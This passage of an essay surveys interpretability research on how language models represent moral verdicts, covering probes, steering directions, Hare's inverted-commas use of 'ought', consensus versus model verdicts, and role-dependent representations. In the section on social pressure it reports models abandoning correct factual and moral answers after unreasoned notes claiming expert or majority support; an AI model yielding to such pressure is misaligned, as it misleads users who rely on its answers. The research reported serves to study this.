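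Their later checks weaken that conclusion. When they reworded the scenarios without changing the meaning, the probes' new predictions correlated only weakly with the original ones. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or option B but didn't make its moral answers more accurate. The probes may therefore have picked up the style of each part of the benchmark, or the letter the model was about to choose. Such a probe could fail to transfer even if the model used one scale for every judgment.

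*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports a different structure in 13 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each of six moral systems had its own direction within a small shared subspace, which the paper calls an endorsement subspace. The directions were distinguishable, but one system's direction could replace another's in producing the model's verdicts, though some substitutions worked better than others. The subspace existed before post-training, and supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) reshaped it.

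This result conflicts with how Xu and colleagues interpret their transfer failures, but not necessarily with their measurements. A classifier can tell two directions apart even if they have similar effects on the output. Given the problems with the probes fitted on ETHICS, the substitution evidence is more informative about how models reach verdicts. It doesn't show that endorsement is specific to morality, because it compares moral systems only with one another and so doesn't test whether verdicts on etiquette or taste use the same subspace.

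### Subject and verdict

The shared heads and the moral directions seem to conflict largely because the experiments compare different things. Reblitz-Richardson compares moral sentences with neutral ones, so a probe can succeed by detecting moral subject matter. Liga and colleagues compare a better act with a worse one, so a component has to help distinguish which is better.

Liga and colleagues used steering experiments to separate moral judgment from other kinds of evaluation within the same models. They computed a direction by averaging the difference in hidden state between the better and worse versions of pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. Adding this direction to the hidden state made all 14 models judge both versions of a pair more favourably, by 40% to 240% of the usual gap between the two versions. This held for moral pairs, pairs about other norms and pairs about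 things. A direction computed from moral pairs alone was similar; its cosine similarity with the first was between 0.72 and 0.94.

They also computed a direction by averaging the difference between moral phrases and phrases about other norms. Adding it made the models more likely to call something a moral matter when asked what kind of matter it was. But when the prompt asked for an evaluation, adding it lowered the verdicts on every kind of pair. So the models have one direction that helps identify a subject as moral and another that moves verdicts of all kinds.

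The controls explain less of the disagreement with Yu and colleagues, who also compared morality with social convention and found that the two differ somewhat in the hidden states. Liga and colleagues agree that they differ, since their models could name the standard. The two groups disagree about how much that difference contributes to the verdict, and the removal experiments suggest it contributes little in models of this size.

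### Evaluation without facts

A direction that moves moral and non-moral verdicts together is evidence of a general capacity for evaluation, but it doesn't show that the model stores moral claims as facts. The direction that Liga and colleagues used makes the model less likely to describe mocking a child as "wrong", whereas a push towards "true" should make it more likely to accept "Mocking a child is wrong".

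If Ying and colleagues' moral test set was balanced, their probes must have detected whether a verdict matched the act, not just how good the act was. The model may first evaluate the act, using the heads it also uses for manners and taste, and then compare the verdict with that evaluation. Moral and factual claims could share this comparison step even if they don't share the evaluation.

Moral judgment and other kinds of evaluation also share an element that comes from the form of the answer. *Decoded but Unused* (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, each in a sympathetic and a condemning version. In the chat model, the direction from condemning to sympathetic had a cosine of 0.31 with the direction that favours the answer "Yes" over "No". The cosine was 0.16 for "True" over "False", 0.09 for "right" over "wrong", and at most 0.05 for neutral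 pairs such as "cat" and "dog". A moral story can therefore push a model towards "True" just because "True" is a favourable answer. This fits the assent part of the Valence-Assent Axis.

In the same model before post-training, a probe could still tell sympathetic versions from condemning ones with 92% accuracy, but the framing had almost no effect on the answers. That contrast may partly reflect the question format, since models without post-training have had less training in answering yes or no. Liga and colleagues also found their shared heads in such models, by having them complete sentences.

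The overlap between moral and other evaluations doesn't clearly favour either side in metaethics. A noncognitivist might welcome the link with taste, since "The mural is ugly" can naturally be read as expressing an attitude. But the same heads also serve judgments about evidence, such as whether someone was right to trust a statistic, and many philosophers think those can be true or false. The result mainly counts against treating moral verdicts as unlike any other kind of output.

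Adding ordinary facts to Liga and colleagues' design would bring it closer to the question about truth. Researchers could use factual pairs such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan" alongside moral pairs such as "Mocking a child is wrong" and "Comforting a child is wrong". They could have the model complete "This statement is" with "true" or "false" after each sentence, and measure how much the heads contribute to the answer. If removing the heads damaged the moral answers much more than the factual ones, the model would be relying on evaluation to decide which moral sentences to call true. If it damaged both equally, the heads would be better described as helping the model accept statements of either kind, and moral and factual claims would be alike in how the model accepts them.

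## Whose moral verdict a probe reads

A model might represent "Mocking a child is wrong" as true, just as it does "Paris is in France", because it treats the moral sentence as a factual claim about what people condemn. Several claims are easy to confuse here, and only the one in the first row is moral.

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Eating meat is wrong. | Disputed |
| Most people think that eating meat is wrong. | Run a survey |
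| The annotators marked eating meat as wrong. | Look at the dataset |
| The character I am playing thinks that eating meat is wrong. | Read the prompt or the story |

Any of the other three claims could be true even if eating meat is fine. A truth direction fitted on facts about cities could sort them into true and false without raising any problem in metaethics. If a model represents "Eating meat is wrong" as shorthand for one of them, the direction will sort that sentence too.

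### "Ought" in inverted commas

People sometimes use moral words only to report a standard that others accept. Hare thought that "ought" normally guides action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* explains that, on this view, anyone who sincerely agrees that a person ought to do something has an overriding desire that the person do it. But in *The Language of Morals* (1952), Hare also described a use of "ought" without this force. Someone who says "You ought to go and call on the So-and-sos" may mean only that a generally accepted standard requires the visit. Hare called this the inverted-commas use, because the speaker could put quotation marks around "ought".

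Hare suggested that people whose standards have become very stable may gradually slip into this use. *Logic Fact and representation*, a study of Hare's philosophy, doubts that acquiring a standard would by itself remove the desire that went with it. It also asks whether a speaker could report the standard and still want the visit to happen. If a speaker could do both, evidence that a model represents a community's standard would not show that the model has no attitude of its own.

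Hare uses the distinction to explain the amoralist, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* describes as someone who seems to make moral judgments but is indifferent to them. He argues that amoralists make only inverted-commas judgments. They know what counts as wrong, much as an atheist can know what counts as a sin.

A similar distinction came up in a dispute over promises. Searle argued that "Jones ought to pay Smith five dollars" follows from facts about what Jones said. One objection was that an anthropologist studying the community could conclude only that, according to its members, Jones ought to pay. Searle replied that this second argument doesn't make the first one invalid. Flew (1964), in *On Not Deriving "Ought" from "Is"*, answered that a participant who uses the group's value words without reservation is committed to its values, while someone giving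 a detached report of how the group uses those words is not.

A language model, like the anthropologist, learned moral words from other people, in its case through their text. Children also learn these words from other people, but they grow up to use them as participants. Participants differ from observers in what they go on to do, and an experiment on descriptive claims suggests how to look for that difference in a model. Kumar and colleagues had their models play a game of sending money to a partner, who may return some of it. Models trained on documents about exploitative users expected less back and sent less to people than models trained on documents about helpful users. The documents therefore affected the models' choices as well as their descriptions of users.

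Researchers could run a moral version of this experiment by training a model on documents that condemn a harmless act, then checking whether the model avoids the act when nobody has asked about it. If the model did, it would be using the verdict to guide its behavior as well as to report a standard, although a model that prefers to conform would behave the same way.

### What annotators' labels leave open

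A probe fitted to the ETHICS labels learns to predict the annotators' verdicts. Suppose that annotators mark 500 of 1,000 acts as wrong, and that a model disagrees with them on 25 of those acts and on 25 of the other 500. A probe that read the model's own verdicts perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.95 against the labels. A probe that read the annotators' verdicts perfectly would have an AUROC of 1.0, so fitting would favour it. If the model and the annotators agreed on every act, both probes would score 1.0, and the labels couldn't be used to tell whose verdicts a probe reads.

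Better agreement with annotators therefore can't rule out the consensus reading, in which the probe detects only what people condemn, and neither can adding more acts of the same kind.

The consensus reading also offers a simple explanation of why Ying and colleagues' probes transferred from facts to moral verdicts. If the model represents "This is wrong" as "People would call this wrong", the probes transferred from one set of descriptive facts to another. A cognitivist can explain the transfer equally well by saying that the model has moral beliefs.

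### Acts on which people and the model disagree

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need acts on which the model's verdict differs from most people's. They could ask for the model's verdict in several wordings, ask it separately what most people think, and survey real people. The best test items would be the acts on which the model's verdict stays the same across wordings and its answer about what most people think matches the survey.

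| Model's verdict | Majority's verdict | Score of "X is wrong" if the probe reads the model's verdict | Score of "X is wrong" if the probe reads consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | High | High |
| Wrong | Not wrong | High | Low |
| Not wrong | Wrong | Low | High |
| Not wrong | Not wrong | Low | Low |

Only the two middle rows distinguish between the readings. The statement "Most people think X is wrong" would be a useful control, because a working truth direction should score it by the majority's verdict in all four rows.

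Moral dilemmas are a good place to look for such acts. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) tested 28 models on 687 clear scenarios and 680 ambiguous ones. Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear scenarios and were uncertain in the ambiguous ones. Models have since become more decisive. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on a selection of the ambiguous scenarios, and 19 leaned towards following the moral rule at stake.

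Sauter and Schirmer also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the scenarios. They classified each verdict as keeping the rule, breaking it or undecided. The six models whose agreement they list matched people's verdicts 35% to 65% of the time. Many of the mismatches could be useful test items, but not those where the model or the people were undecided.

Their main experiment varied the context. In one scenario, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The variations spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule, described the victims' suffering vividly, or replaced strangers with people close to the decision-maker, such as family. Most variations made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to break the rule. Models on average responded most to the benefits, whereas people responded most to the relationship, which moved them by about 12 points, compared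 with 8 for the benefits.

These shifts don't show that models lack moral views, since killing to save your family and killing to save strangers may deserve different verdicts. But they do provide more cases in which a model and the public disagree. A model could agree with people about the strangers and disagree about the family, and researchers could check whether the probe's score changes between the two cases in line with the model's verdict or the public's.

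Steering would give a more controlled test. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Sauter and Schirmer found directions that strengthened or cancelled the effect of context on the model's choices. Steering along these directions doesn't change what people think, so if it changed the probe's score for "Killing the leader is wrong" but not for "Most people think killing the leader is wrong", the probe would seem to be reading something closer to the model's own verdict.

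### Moral answers under social pressure

A model's own verdict is a useful standard only if it is reasonably stable. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, tested how easily social pressure changes it. They gave nine models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones from ETHICS, each with two options. They added a note saying, without giving reasons, that experts or a large majority favoured one option. Helpful notes favoured the benchmark's answer, while misleading notes favoured the other option. The table shows average results for the most strongly worded notes.

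| | Factual questions | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers matching the benchmark before the note | 69.1% | 50.3% |
| Wrong answers changed by a helpful note | 40.2% | 36.8% |
| Right answers changed by a misleading note | 31.8% | 37.1% |

Helpful notes had more effect than misleading ones on factual questions, but not on moral ones. Six of the nine models showed the difference on factual questions. It was proportionally largest in GPT-4o, which changed 20.9% of its wrong answers and 6.4% of its right ones. Kim and Flanigan suggest that models may have an internal anchor for facts that they lack for moral questions.

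The moral result is weak evidence for this, because the models matched the benchmark only about half the time before they saw any note. With two options, that is what guessing would achieve. If the labels have nothing to do with a model's answers or with how firmly it holds them, then

P(change | answer matches label) = P(change | answer doesn't match label)

The two rates would be equal whether the model's moral beliefs were weak or strong.

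The low accuracy may come from the format. When at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer, it matched the label only about 51% of the time. A shared preference for one letter would produce this pattern, because A and B were each correct on half the questions.

Kim and Flanigan checked whether the models were just less confident about moral questions. Among answers given a probability above 0.9, misleading notes changed 41.2% of the moral ones and 19.3% of the factual ones. This suggests that the models' moral beliefs are weaker, rather than that their moral answers are less settled. But misleading notes changed only 19.6% of the moral answers with a probability below 0.5, so the least confident moral answers were the most stable. The probability of an answer letter therefore seems to be a poor measure of moral conviction.

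The study also offers a rough check on the consensus reading. If a model took "wrong" to mean "condemned by most people", telling it that nearly everyone holds a view should be especially persuasive on moral questions. Misleading notes about a majority changed 34.3% of correct answers to moral questions and 26.8% of correct answers to factual ones. Misleading notes about experts changed 40.2% and 32.8%, about six points more on both kinds of question. This counts slightly against the consensus reading, although the problem with the labels affects these figures too.

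When Kim and Flanigan asked for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer, both kinds of note changed about 51% of the relevant moral answers. In one example, a model reasoned that staying up late to help your boss is commonly accepted and concluded that it is morally acceptable. That inference would be sound if "acceptable" meant only that people commonly accept it.

A better comparison would use questions that a model answers the same way across several wordings and with the answer letters swapped. Researchers could match the factual and moral questions for this stability, then apply pressure for or against the model's own answer instead of the benchmark's. If moral answers still changed more often, that would be better evidence of weaker moral belief. If the difference disappeared, the original result probably reflected less settled answers to the moral questions.

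### The character in the conversation

Even a stable verdict may belong to a role the model is playing. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a direction for factuality in Gemma 3 27B, using yes-or-no questions with no earlier conversation and reading the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". When they then told the model that it was "opposite day" and showed it two examples of reversed answers, false answers scored higher on this direction than true ones. A direction fitted on ethical questions also reversed.

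This reversal resembles that of Gilg and colleagues' preference vector under a lying persona more closely than Ying and colleagues' result for dishonest role-play, where truth probes fell to near chance. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the direction tracked which answer the situation called for, so they refitted the factual direction with opposite-day examples included. It then had to separate true from false answers in both settings. They didn't report a similar correction for ethics, so a better-fitted ethics direction might not reverse.

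The refitted factual direction still changed during longer conversations. One was about whether the model is conscious. In another, the model's lines praised the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described the model as a god. The researchers put both conversations in Gemma's context rather than having Gemma generate them. By the end, the direction still sorted basic science questions correctly, but it reversed for questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences).

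In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. The scores swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was playing. Science fiction stories on related themes changed the scores much less. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the changes reflect the role the model is playing, not a deeper change in what it knows or believes.

Moral questions could behave the same way. After a long conversation in which a model defends euthanasia, a probe's score for "Euthanasia is wrong" might reflect only the position the model has been defending. To test this, researchers could script an argument about euthanasia and, after each turn, score that sentence along with "Most people think euthanasia is wrong" and "Torturing prisoners for fun is wrong". If only the score for "Euthanasia is wrong" flipped when the speaker changed, the probe would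 be reading the verdict of the role the model was playing. If all three flipped, the conversation would have disrupted the direction more generally.

A chat model still has a role in an empty conversation, because post-training gives it a default character, the helpful assistant. A verdict that stays the same across many roles is more likely to be the model's own than one that appears only in the assistant role.

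### Disagreement and easy cases

A more basic objection to moral benchmarks is that many moral questions have no correct answer to use as a label. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers evaluating language models' moral competence and found that 52 compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard. They argue that this is a mistake for most complex moral questions, because reasonable people disagree about them. A majority vote doesn't solve the problem, since different ways of combining people's judgments give different results, and the combined judgments can be inconsistent even if each person's are consistent.

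Geach's argument about lying can illustrate the inconsistency.

| | Lying is wrong. | If lying is wrong, then getting your little brother to lie is wrong. | Getting your little brother to lie is wrong. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each annotator is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion. A probe that tracked majority opinion perfectly would therefore fail a test of modus ponens on these sentences. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that public opinion often has much the same logical pattern as truth. Cases like this one could still distinguish a probe that tracks opinion from one that tracks truth, without anyone deciding which moral claims are true.

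Snoswell and colleagues would prefer to evaluate whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, consistent and backed by adequate reasons. But they make an exception for "extreme cases", which leaves room to defend benchmarks. Nobody reasonable thinks it is fine to torture a child for fun, and a driver should stop for a pedestrian on the road. A benchmark made of such cases can have labels as secure as any moral labels can be.

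This reply works against the objection from reasonable disagreement, though an error theorist would still deny that the labels are true. It doesn't help with the consensus reading, because nearly everyone agrees on the easiest cases. Disputed cases have no secure labels, but researchers don't need to know who is right to find out whose verdict a probe reads. They can use easy cases to check that the probe works on moral sentences, then use disputed cases, where the model's verdict can differ from the majority's, to see which verdict the probe's scores follow.
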